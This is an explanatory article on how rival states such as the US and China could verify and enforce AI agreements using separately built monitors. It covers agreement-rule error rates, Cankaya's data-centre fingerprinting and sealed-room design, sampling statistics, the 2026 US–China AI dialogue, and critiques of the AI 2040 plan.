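# Separately built enforcers: how rival states could police an agreement without a neutral party they both trust

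## What it means for rivals to build separate enforcers

Separately built enforcers are a proposed way for rival states to police an agreement when they have no monitor they both trust. Each state builds, or at least audits, its own system for detecting breaches, and action follows only when the systems' findings satisfy a rule agreed in advance. No state has built such an arrangement for artificial intelligence, but researchers have published designs, and governments have run arrangements that resemble parts of it in arms control, missile custody and truce supervision.

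Suppose two states, A and B, agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation without first telling the other. Training is the stage at which developers produce a model, by running very large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. B wants evidence that A is keeping its word, which makes B the verifying party and A the monitored party. In a reciprocal agreement, each state is both. B offers to install its own monitoring equipment in A's data centres, but A refuses because the equipment could leak its secrets or report breaches that never happened. A offers to send its own usage logs instead, but B refuses because A could edit them. They look for a neutral inspectorate but cannot agree on one, because most organisations that know enough about advanced AI to check it are based in one of the two countries or depend on one of them.

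*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a very similar agreement between the United States and China. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, assumes that both governments gain more from early warning of each other's large training runs than they lose by disclosing their own. The agreement depends heavily on this assumption, because a state that expects a short lead in AI to become a lasting one has little reason to accept monitoring, however the monitor is designed.

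### Three routes to an enforcer that both sides accept

The most familiar way to police an agreement is to use a trusted third party. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, works roughly this way. Having one body run one system and give one verdict is cheap and clear. But both rivals have to believe the body is neutral, even though its staff come from particular countries and its budget comes from governments. A's worry about B's equipment becomes a worry about B's influence over the inspectors.

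Alternatively, the rivals can design one system together, examine every part of it, and both accept what it reports. Daley's proposal comes closest to this. Each country's law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow set of those records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site when the evidence pointed to a breach. But both sides have to be satisfied with every component of a joint system, and either may suspect the other of hiding something in a part it supplied. Joint work is also slow. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing ideas for detecting nuclear explosions that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban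 Treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that shared testing can come before a political agreement, but adds that AI does not allow decades.

A and B each build a complete enforcement system that does the same job, and an agreement rule sets how many systems must agree before anything happens. The main argument for this approach is that each party needs to trust only its own system, so the two don't have to find one they both trust. Each system is called "unilaterally trusted" because only its builder trusts it.

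Suppose both systems must report a breach before any action follows. Then A is penalized only if its own system has reported a breach by A. If A is confident that its system raises a false alarm in at most 1% of innocent cases, it can be equally confident that the chance of a wrongful penalty in an innocent case is at most 1%, however badly B's system works and whatever B has hidden in it. A does not have to inspect or understand B's system. B can reason the same way about its own system.

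This guarantee covers only false accusations, though. A also wants the agreement to catch B's breaches, and under the same rule nothing happens to B until B's own system agrees. To be sure that no breach is missed, A would need a rule that lets its own system act alone, but B would then claim the same right, and A would lose its protection against false accusation. No rule for two systems gives a party both guarantees if it trusts only its own system. Separately built systems that must agree therefore protect each party from false accusation, but they catch a rival's breaches only if the rival's system reports what it observes even when its builder wants otherwise.

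Building the enforcers separately also does nothing to protect each state's secrets, and may expose more of them, because B's system must collect some information about A's data centres to work. Daley lists what a monitor might request to establish that a training run stayed below a threshold: the number of chips, how they are connected, how heavily the operator uses them, the network traffic and the workload. From these B could learn how fast A can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites support national-security work. Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability, which means that the monitored party can check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He grants that nobody knows whether monitoring of advanced AI computing can meet this requirement against a hostile state.

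Each state must also be able to build an enforcer and stand behind it, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit within the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in testing advanced models, but its arrangements with AI companies are voluntary and it has no say over whether they release a model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, but this covers only a small part of the field. China has many interested agencies but none clearly empowered to evaluate models. Asia Society drew these conclusions about talks, but they apply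 with more force to a machine whose verdicts would bind the state.

### Detecting a breach and acting on it

An enforcer detects breaches, as a monitor does, and also triggers or applies a consequence. Most proposals for verifying agreements on AI cover only monitoring. They specify how the verifying party would learn of a breach and leave the response to governments. This is understandable, since building a sensor is an engineering problem and imposing a penalty is a diplomatic one. But agreements usually come under strain at the response stage, when somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and the accused state has a strong incentive to say that it is not.

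In Daley's scheme, the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. He suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. He also points out that timing separates AI from older arms control, because a trained model is a file and a breach is hard to undo once the owner has copied it. A regime that detects a forbidden run only at that stage, he writes, "provides information, not a warning," so the remedy has to come while the run is still going.

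The need for speed favours automatic enforcement, which makes errors more harmful. Diplomats can sort out a monitor's false alarm, but if an enforcer responds to one by shutting down chips, a hospital or an air force may lose its computing before anyone has looked at the evidence. The rules for how many systems must agree, and what happens when they do not, therefore matter much more for enforcers than for monitors.

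### Agreement rules and default outcomes

A system can miss a breach, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a breach that did not occur. Suppose each system misses 10% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1% of innocent cases, and that the errors are independent, so a mistake by one system does not make a mistake by another more likely.

Suppose each of two systems misses 10% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1% of innocent cases, and their errors are independent. If either system can trigger action alone, a breach escapes only when both miss it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of breaches, but the rate of false alarms rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. If both systems must agree, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of breaches escape, but both raise a false alarm together in only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of innocent cases.

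With three systems and a rule that two must agree, a breach escapes if at least two systems miss it. If each system independently misses 10% of breaches, exactly two miss a breach 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 2.8%. If each system independently raises a false alarm in 1% of innocent cases, the same calculation gives a false alarm under the two-out-of-three rule in about 0.03% of them.

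When breaches are rare, the effect of these rates is easier to see in counts than in percentages. Suppose, for illustration, that the systems examine 10,000 cases a year, of which 10 are real breaches.

| Agreement rule | Breaches missed | False alarms in innocent cases | Breaches caught in the year (of 10) | False alarms in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 10% | 1% | 9 | 100 |
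| Either of two | 1% | about 2% | 9.9 | 199 |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% | 8.1 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | about 0.03% | 9.7 | 3 |

A single system would produce about eleven false accusations for every breach it caught. Requiring two systems to agree would remove nearly all of those accusations but miss about one more breach a year. Requiring agreement from two of three systems would produce fewer false accusations than a single system and also catch more breaches, which makes it the obvious choice on these figures. But if A and B have each built one system, the third decides every case on which theirs disagree, so they would again have to find a neutral builder.

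Even good systems usually disagree once one of them has raised an alarm. With two systems, in the same imaginary year, neither reports a breach in about 9,800 cases, both report one in about 9, and only one does in about 200. The default outcome is what happens when the systems disagree or one of them is silent, so it settles more than twenty times as many alarms as joint reports do. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the disagreements involves a real breach. If the default is to do nothing, about two breaches a year go unpunished; if it is to impose the penalty, the parties punish the innocent nearly 200 times.

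The natural compromise is to send people to look, but a dispute from 1963 suggests how hard it would be to agree to 200 visits. Early that year the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The visits mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides had other differences, but they never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, not findings from seismology. Choosing an agreement rule requires the same kind of judgement.

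The agreement needs a rule for how to count a system that is not reporting. Suppose each system is down 5% of the time, at random, and both must still agree. If a system that is down counts as reporting no breach, each system catches a breach with probability 0.95 × 0.9, and together they miss about 27% of breaches instead of 19%. If it counts as reporting a breach, misses fall slightly, to about 18%, but false alarms rise from 0.01% to about 0.35%. Under the first rule, a state that plans to cheat gains by letting its own system fail. Under the second, it has a reason to keep both systems running, and its rival has a reason to break one.

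The parties could use different rules for different consequences. Either system alone could trigger a request for more records, which does little harm if the alarm is false, while a penalty that stops chips could require both systems to agree. This fits Daley's graduated consequences, and the many disagreements between the systems would lead only to requests for records. Requiring both systems for the heavier penalty would still miss 19% of violations.

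All these figures assume honest systems whose errors are independent. Two systems that failed on exactly the same breaches would miss 10% under either rule, so the second would add nothing to detection. Engineers call this tendency to fail together correlated error. Programs written by separate teams to the same specification provide evidence on how independent errors are in practice, and inspectors nominated by rival governments provide evidence on honesty. Error rates also depend on access, since B's system misses more when A lets it see less. Daley expects a self-reinforcing cycle in which fear of spying leads to restricted data, restricted data leaves doubt about compliance, and doubt leads the other side to demand more access.

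### Where the US–China talks stand

Talks between Washington and Beijing have not reached any of this. Their first government dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel being run by diplomats and White House officials, without institutions that had both technical capacity and authority over advanced models.

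Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meetings in 2026 led to a new dialogue on AI, which China announced after their May summit in Beijing. In September, the two countries' lead trade negotiators, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, set up the dialogue and held a first session, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House published its own account after Xi's visit to Washington that month. As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and lists a next exchange by November 2026 and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes the same exchange and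 channel but uses the term AI.

The incident channel is the most concrete item. It carries only what each government chooses to tell the other, so it is neither a monitor nor an enforcer. The White House gave no starting date for it. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information the two sides would share.

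In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier raised the possibility of protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These subjects do not include checking whether the other side complies with a limit.

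The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the following day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His statement, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also rules out autonomous AI "for major military actions". This is the closest the 2026 talks came to a limit on AI, and it has no monitor. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two have yet to decide which operations count as major. Even with a definition, the rule would be hard to check from outside,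 because satellites and chip logs would record little about whether a human is in the chain of command.

Signals about anything stronger are mixed. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. But he also said that both he and Xi want regulations, according to a Fox News report relayed by Bloomberg in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A Reuters report on the trip, carried by AsiaOne, mentions no separate session of the dialogue that Bessent and He lead, although one was due by the end of November. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

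## Data-centre checks by computers that each side built

The most detailed plan for monitoring AI data centres in this way is Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Devices inside a data centre take a fingerprint of all data going in and out, and the verifying party receives only the fingerprints. It later picks some at random, and computers belonging to each rival and to a third party repeat the matching work in a sealed room on the site. The system only monitors, leaving penalties to governments. An earlier paper by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), specifies the device that takes the fingerprints.

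Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the two parties are rival governments, each acting together with its domestic companies. The monitored government wants to break the rules undetected, and the verifying government wants to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and training data.

Cankaya thinks checking a total, such as the size of training runs in Daley's agreement, reveals too little. His sample rules would require developers to register models and get them approved before using them, and would ban uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. He thinks the hardest breach to catch is an approved model doing forbidden work. A monitor that can catch this can also catch unapproved models and hidden training, but it needs evidence about each computation.

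### From a customer's question to a stored hash

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in state A's data centre, and state B is the verifying party. A has grouped a few hundred AI chips into a closed unit, which data can enter or leave only through a monitored optical fibre. A splitter divides the light in the fibre, so the question reaches the chips and a copy goes to a network tap, a small device that B relies on. The answer leaves by the same route, and the tap gets a copy of that too. The tap receives all traffic as a stream of bytes, without distinguishing questions from file transfers. It cuts the stream into blocks and computes a hash of each one.

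A hash is a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, that a public formula computes from data of any size. Changing one character in the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from its hash or to find two pieces of data with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. Once B holds the hashes of the question and the answer, A can keep both texts secret but cannot later hand over an edited version, because its hash would not match.

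A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so B could hash every possible token and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could try every plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens in a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or computing each hash over a longer stretch of traffic.

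A also has to be sure that B's tap sends out only hashes. A second splitter, on the fibre that carries the hashes to B, gives A a copy of the signal that B receives, and A checks the hashes by recomputing them from its own records. The tap could still hide information in the timing of the signal or in slight variations of the light, so A passes the signal through its own equipment, which converts it to electricity and back to light and sends it on at regular or random intervals. B in turn has to be sure that A has not altered the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to B's device. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a message. Instead, both parties record when the hashes arrive.

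A keeps the plain data for as long as the agreement requires. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this would be at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the data centre's cost. A also writes a manifest that lists what A says each stretch of hashes represents.

### Random numbers that neither side chooses

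Ordinary network traffic could serve as a covert channel, because every connection carries technical fields, such as port numbers and starting sequence numbers, that the sender normally picks. A could get the results of a hidden computation past the tap by encoding them in these fields. The Secure Gateway Device in the Fingerprinting paper overwrites the fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Engineers call such a device an active warden.

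The warden could close the channel by filling the fields with fixed values, but outsiders who can predict these values can hijack a connection. The values have to be random, and whichever party supplied the random numbers could use them to pass messages. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol. A's device and B's device each pick a number and exchange hashes of the numbers. Only then do they reveal the numbers themselves, and each device checks the other's number against its hash. The result combines the two digit by digit, with a 1 wherever they differ. If A picked 1011 and B picked 0110, the result is 1101. (Real numbers would be far longer, so that neither party could guess the other's from its hash.)

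Each party had to commit to its number before seeing the other's, so neither could steer the result. The result is random if either number is, so each party need only ensure that its own is. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk so that they don't delay the traffic. Both parties can watch the warden's output to confirm that it used the right numbers.

### Why the rivals share glass and no chips

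A single chip that both states trusted would make most of this unnecessary, but Cankaya advises the field to give up on building one. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya and colleagues add that nobody can patch such a flaw once the chip is in place. A commenter on the copy of the draft on the online forum LessWrong, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, pointed out that statistical tests of the chip's output would catch that particular flaw. But the tests would have to anticipate every other kind of tampering. Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on jointly trusted electronics for three decades and, by Cankaya's account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

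Cankaya says a side should not trust any chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. The two sides therefore share only parts that contain no logic. The simplest is the splitter, since one common type consists of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. The others are the data diode, which lets light travel in only one direction, and the enclosure around the equipment, which keeps signals from getting out by another route. If inspecting a part would destroy it, he wants the part to be easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory without notice.

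These parts work only inside a guarded building. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cabling, the outer perimeter, and the servers' radio and sound emissions. The Fingerprinting paper sets guarding aside as a separate problem, though its design depends on the gateway being the only way out.

### The sealed room

Later, B picks a few of its stored hashes at random and asks A to account for them. The request enters a sealed room in A's data centre through a one-way link. A supplies the plain data behind those hashes and the technical details needed to repeat the computation. The data does not leave the site, even in encrypted form.

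The room holds at least three computers. A trusts one, B trusts another and a third party trusts the third. They come from different suppliers and should share as little code and design as possible, because similar machines tend to have similar weaknesses. Each receives the same input and checks that the data matches the hashes. It then runs the model again on the customer's question to see whether this produces the recorded answer. It also screens the work against the rules, for example by checking that the model was on the approved list. Judging whether the customer was asking for something forbidden may need an AI inspector.

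The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If they find nothing suspicious, the message to B can contain only the hashes B asked about. Otherwise, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

Running a large model takes fast, complicated hardware that few states can make entirely at home. Cankaya addresses this by splitting each party's computer in two. A small, simple device, which the party builds itself, controls the chip and compares the answers. The chip is a fast commercial AI chip that does the heavy calculation, and nobody has to trust it. The small device sends it the inputs but not the answer that A claims to have produced, so a compromised chip cannot copy that answer and can pass the check only by doing the calculation.

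The agreement rule gives each party a guarantee that rests on its own machine. No verdict leaves the room unless A's computer produced an identical one, so B's computer cannot slip A's secrets into it. The room also cannot issue a clean verdict unless B's computer found the work clean. If B's computer finds a breach and A's does not, no verdict comes out, and B knows that something is wrong. B gets less from two enforcers that must agree before acting, because a breach goes unpunished if the rival's system stays silent.

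The third computer can only block a verdict, not outvote the other two, so its builder does not have to be neutral. The rivals therefore don't need to find a third party they both trust. The third computer also reduces the chance that a flaw common to two machines will go unnoticed. The drawback is that one more machine handles A's secrets and may break down.

### Why the repetition has to be exact

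A hash changes completely when one character changes, so an answer that is almost the same as the original fails the check. AI chips may not give identical answers, because they round their results and the order of the sums affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model performs billions of such operations, so a small difference can occasionally change a word.

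Cankaya would require A to record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips divide the work, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this record, software can reproduce the original rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has shown this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

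Accepting near matches would open a covert channel, because A could choose among the answers that pass. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token under an earlier checking method that tolerates small differences. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that is about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, since they assume that A controls every answer, but the channel is far larger than the others they expect to remain. Accepting near matches would also make the three computers disagree even when no one is cheating.

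One LessWrong commenter objected that every part of the software would have to repeat its results exactly, and that any update could silently break this. Much of the software belongs to vendors who do not publish their code. The commenter expected the requirement to slow most work and drive both honest and forbidden computing to unmonitored sites. Cankaya replied that common programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's published code for its V4 model does so at any batch size. The commenter accepted this for running finished models, but not for training them, because each training step depends on the state left by earlier steps.

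Cankaya agrees that training is a separate problem. He suggests checking the use of finished models first and relying on audits of new models until methods for checking training are ready. The design is therefore least ready for a rule like Daley's, which concerns training, but it could still help enforce one indirectly. If B can confirm that A's chips spent nearly all their time answering customers' queries, B can conclude that they had little time left for a large undeclared training run.

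### What a random sample can show

B can check only a tiny fraction of what a large data centre does. If a share p of the work breaks the rules and B checks n randomly chosen pieces, the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on honest work, and B misses the breach only if all n of them do. For p = 1% and n = 300, the chance that every check comes up clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so B finds a breach about 95% of the time. If 300 checks come up clean, B can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the work broke the rules. Cankaya gives these figures:

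| Random checks, all clean | Highest breach rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 1% breach rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so 300 checks give as much information about a million chips as about a thousand. But small percentages of a large total still matter. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, and one per cent of that is 170 million. He leaves open how much hidden computing would give a cheat a strategic advantage, and without that figure nobody can say how many checks B needs.

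The formula also assumes that B's computer detects every breach it checks. If it missed 10% of them at random, B would need 332 clean checks instead of 299, only 33 more, to rule out a 1% breach rate with 95% confidence. But if B's software can never detect a certain type of breach, no number of checks will reveal it. Cankaya's partial remedy is to keep the records so that B can recheck old work with better software.

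Sampling also makes a rival method more practical. With a zero-knowledge proof, A could convince B that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data, so they wouldn't need the sealed room. Such proofs are slow. One published system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), so a chip can make about 108 proofs a day. If 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips did nothing but make proofs, a day without a failed proof would rule out a breach rate above about 0.028%. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, but he extrapolates from much smaller models. Nobody has yet combined such a proof with the exact rounding either, so he treats proofs as a fallback once the technique matures.

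### When the computers disagree

A fails the check outright if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match its hash. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, Cankaya calls for an investigation, because A may have lied about the work or supplied wrong technical details, or the equipment may be faulty. If the three computers reach different verdicts, no verdict leaves the room, and this also triggers an investigation.

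Cankaya leaves the investigation out of scope, calling it partly a political question. But he says the parties should test the system beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and should agree on a series of steps that reveal more and more until they can attribute the problem to a technical error or to cheating. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory. If the parties get used to excusing mismatches, a cheat can pass off violations as errors, but the agreement won't last long if they treat every mismatch as a breach.

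Disagreement between the computers can also leak secrets. B's computer has seen A's data, and it could give a wrong verdict on purpose. B then learns one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, from whether a verdict comes out. Cankaya proposes a fault budget, a rate set in advance above which the parties treat faults as suspicious. A budget of ten faults a year would let B learn about ten bits a year. That is far too little to steal a model, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits from this room could matter. The budget also has to allow for accidental faults, and the more often the equipment fails by accident, the more deliberate faults B can hide.

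Ordinary hardware fails often. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from Meta's published record of training its Llama 3 model, that about one unexpected failure occurs per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 96 a day in a data centre with 200,000 chips. These are failures of the monitored chips, not the computers in the room, but the verifying party would also have to judge whether a failure of those computers was an accident or an excuse.

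The screening step may produce even more false alarms. Several LessWrong commenters argued that AI inspectors would often flag innocent work, and that a cheat could then rely on the other side dismissing the alarms. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. Even if the inspectors wrongly flagged only one in a million, they would raise a few false alarms every day. One commenter concluded that the false-alarm rate cannot be left to diplomats, because it is a property of the detector and limits what any investigation can establish.

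This objection is serious because the system gives no verdict when the computers differ, so the hardest cases go to an investigation that nobody has designed. This gap matters less for simple rules, such as a list of approved models, because the computers should seldom differ on them, but it matters a great deal for rules about what customers may use a model for.

### Undeclared sites and cost

The system checks only the data centres it is installed in. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the two sides would at least need a chip-tracking method that both trusted, since a government and its companies could otherwise build data centres without the rival knowing. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem, but said he had left it out of scope and called its solutions more political than technical. An earlier research note by Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network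 Taps*, assumes that large concentrations of computing power are hard to hide. A draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on tracking AI chips to enforce its limits, and acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

Training that spans several data centres is also difficult to check, because the links between sites carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya expects very large single sites to make such training unnecessary. If a state insisted on it, he would treat each site separately and have the verifying party sample the links at random, without the monitored party knowing which link would be sampled or when.

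Cankaya's targets are for the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors, and for states to be able to install it in existing data centres within weeks or months. One LessWrong commenter thought even this was too ambitious for now and preferred something cheap and coarse. Cloud providers already collect operating data that can help to distinguish training from the use of finished models. A suspicious pattern in that data would not prove anything, but it could prompt an inspection, which would fit Daley's graduated responses well.

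### Verifying a whole data centre

The rivals could verify a data centre together from the start, instead of adding devices to one that A has already built, so that both know what is in it before it begins work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack (2025) looks for workable ways to verify agreements on AI and argues that research now can make later agreements cheaper and reduce the security concerns they raise. Cankaya and colleagues trace part of their approach to the report's "digital perimeters", boundaries at which devices commit to all the traffic of a group of chips.

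A mutually verified data centre would give B direct knowledge of the equipment, whereas in Cankaya's design B has to infer what the chips did from the traffic that crossed the boundary. But a full data centre contains far too many chips for the parties to inspect, and neither can prove that the other's chips are free of hidden flaws. Cankaya's design requires joint verification only of a room that could hold as few as three server racks, and the rest of the site needs only a guarded boundary. That makes it more realistic, at least for data centres that already exist.

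Neither approach helps with AI outside data centres. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Much of the AI covered by Trump and Xi's Shenzhen pledge on military decisions could run on such devices.

### Plan A and its critics

The best-known plan that relies on this kind of verification is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The same research group wrote *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of rapid AI progress. In Plan A, the US and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast.

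*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement that would start with the United States and China and extend to every country with a major AI programme or a part in making chips. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all the others could verify what those companies were doing. Kokotajlo argues that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that states can declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. He estimates the initial hardware at less than 10 billion dollars and the added cost at perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

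Plan A also includes an enforcer. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing capacity they had built under it. Either each rival would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the two would build in third countries, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, where destroying a site would be less likely to start a war. A kill switch held by one rival would be as prone to false alarms as a single system that acts alone.

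Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A skips the difficult problem of keeping states in the agreement while technology and the balance of power change. Monitoring can show whether a state broke a rule, but it cannot give the state a reason to stay. Friedman thinks Washington is most likely to refuse the terms that give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. He also argues that the plan relies on the United States commanding its industry as China does, and on China opening itself to auditors as the United States does. He fears that kill switches and exposed data centres would tempt each side to strike first or to act on a false alarm.

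According to Friedman, the plan itself gives only a 3–15% chance that it will happen and about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. He also reports its finding that work on physical inspection, blocking side channels and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's AI computing in about three years.

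Friedman also disputes that the verification is "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the original declarations of computing power and the bodies that settle disputes. Cankaya's design deals reasonably with the first objection, since each party relies on its own hardware. But Cankaya leaves declarations and disputes out of scope, so Friedman's criticism holds on those two points even if every device works. His broader argument, that neither state may want the bargain, concerns the assumption that Daley also had to make, and monitoring cannot settle it.

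Friedman is open to cooperation but would start with narrow obligations, such as advance notice and controlled access to declared civilian data centres, with the right to withdraw. The sealed room could be useful in a scheme that small, because a first trial needs only one data centre on each side.

### What engineers have built

Nobody has built the whole system. The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips could send out about 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They expect purpose-built circuits to reach that speed, and they cite working equipment for each part of the device. Researchers at Rice University, for example, have built an active warden from a programmable network switch. The stock exchange operator Deutsche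 Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store trading traffic, though these guard against cheating traders rather than hostile states. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is the furthest along. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical method for judging whether an answer plausibly came from the claimed model. DiFR tolerates small differences, so the pilot does not yet test exact repetition. The firm is also working on hashing network traffic and on memory wipes, which fill a machine's memory with random data to show that it holds nothing else.

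Several parts of the design have no working version. Cankaya thinks a treaty would require an active warden built directly into circuits, but he knows of none. He also lists as unsolved how to install each party's equipment securely, power the sealed room, and raise an alarm that neither side can suppress. Outside experts have not yet tried to break the design.

Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum version of these checks, in which the monitored party declares its work and the verifying party checks it with add-on devices and a small group of computers that can send out very little data. Governments have not taken this up. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, but the two governments' published accounts of the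 dialogue do not mention any.

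## AI chips with two guard processors and shared signing keys

Cankaya's equipment stays outside the AI chips, so the verifying party has to infer what the chips did from the traffic. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put the monitor beside each chip, where it could also stop the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and two companion papers cover the engineering and international uses. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned all three. Nobody has built a complete flexHEG system.

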